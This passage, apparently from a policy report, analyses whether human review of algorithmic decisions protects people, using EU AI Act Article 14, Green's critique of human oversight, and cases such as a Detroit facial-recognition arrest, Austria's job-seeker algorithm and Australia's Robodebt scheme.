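Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so one objection is enough to prevent action. Suppose each would spot a false match half the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will spot it 75% of the time. But both see the same images and know that the system has reported a match, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the true figure will be between 50% and 75%. The EU or a member state can waive the second check by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate, although false matches can be especially harmful in these areas.

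### Green's case against relying on review

Green concludes from the evidence that legislators should stop treating human review as protection against harmful algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't provide the protection the policies promise, so requiring review makes agencies and the public feel safer about a flawed tool without making the tool safer. Green also argues that an agency that trusts a tool only if staff often override it should improve the tool or stop using it.

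Review also changes who gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a tool to use.

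An agency can also take credit for a tool's strengths while using the reviewer to deflect criticism. Austria's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers and praised it as objective and precise. When people objected, the service described it as only a "second opinion".

Part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers corrected every error. Some people object to predictive policing or police facial recognition no matter how accurate these tools are, because they think the tools expand surveillance or entrench inequality. Correcting errors would not address that objection, and it would make the tools harder to oppose.

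Green proposes that agencies justify both the tool and its review before using them. An agency would first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited. For others, the case for an algorithm would weaken as the decision depends more on individual circumstances and as the algorithm becomes less reliable. The agency would also need evidence that its staff can review the output and that decisions improve as a result. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, then testing the people who will do the job, and monitoring their overrides for racial disparities after launch.

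The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The main difficulty is deciding how much evidence to demand. The Colorado child welfare trial is the sort of study Green has in mind, and it suggests that a tool can improve the decisions of the people who review its output. But the trial took more than a year, and its main result was still uncertain. Few agencies could run one like it. Experiments with online volunteers are cheaper and quicker, but pass-through varies so much between settings that their results may not predict what happens in a particular office.

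A strict standard would also leave many existing practices in place without requiring anyone to justify them. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, its workers were more likely to investigate reports about Black children. Green replies that an agency can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms. That is true, but those reforms would not face the same burden of proof.

The EDPS agrees with much of this. It calls for institutional checks, such as public evaluation and approval before use, and for bans on systems that violate fundamental rights. It is more hopeful than Green that review itself can be improved, by giving reviewers enough time, proper training and real authority, and by regular outside audits. But it sees an urgent need for standard ways to measure whether reviewers catch and correct errors, so regulators do not yet have an agreed test of effective review.

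### Reasons for review besides bias

Even if reviewers leave a statistical bias untouched, there may be other good reasons to have them.

One reason to require human review is that people affected by a decision should be able to get a hearing. The woman in the SCHUFA case believed that some of her data was wrong. Someone in her position needs a person who will listen, check the entry and change the decision if she is right. Whether she gets a fair hearing doesn't depend on whether the lender treats men and women equally overall. Green acknowledges that decisions involving ethics and context call for individual judgment, but doubts that a right to intervention achieves much. People have to know about the right and have the means to use it, and they often wait a long time for a remedy.

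Much of the human review in this report gives the people affected no hearing. A recruiter who goes through a shortlist, for example, never speaks to the rejected applicants. To provide a hearing, an organisation has to tell people about the decision, explain it and give them someone to contact. These steps are closer to Article 22's right to contest than to Article 14's list of abilities.

Review can also make a particular person answerable for the decision, someone who must give reasons for it and answer questions from a court or manager. This works only if that person had real control. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many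 employees processed notices without proper review. Blaming those employees would have left the targets in place. The managers who set the targets and whoever approved the system also needed to answer for the result.

A reviewer may also catch a rare but glaring error. Suppose a fault makes software wrongly reject 20 out of 10,000 applicants, and reviewers reverse 15 of those rejections. Even if all 15 applicants belong to a group of 5,000, that group's acceptance rate rises by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to notice in a study of bias. The review still matters a great deal to those 15 people. However, the EDPS warns that reviewers become less vigilant when a system seldom fails, so they may miss this kind of error. Some X-ray screening systems counter this by inserting images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and telling screeners immediately whether they caught them.
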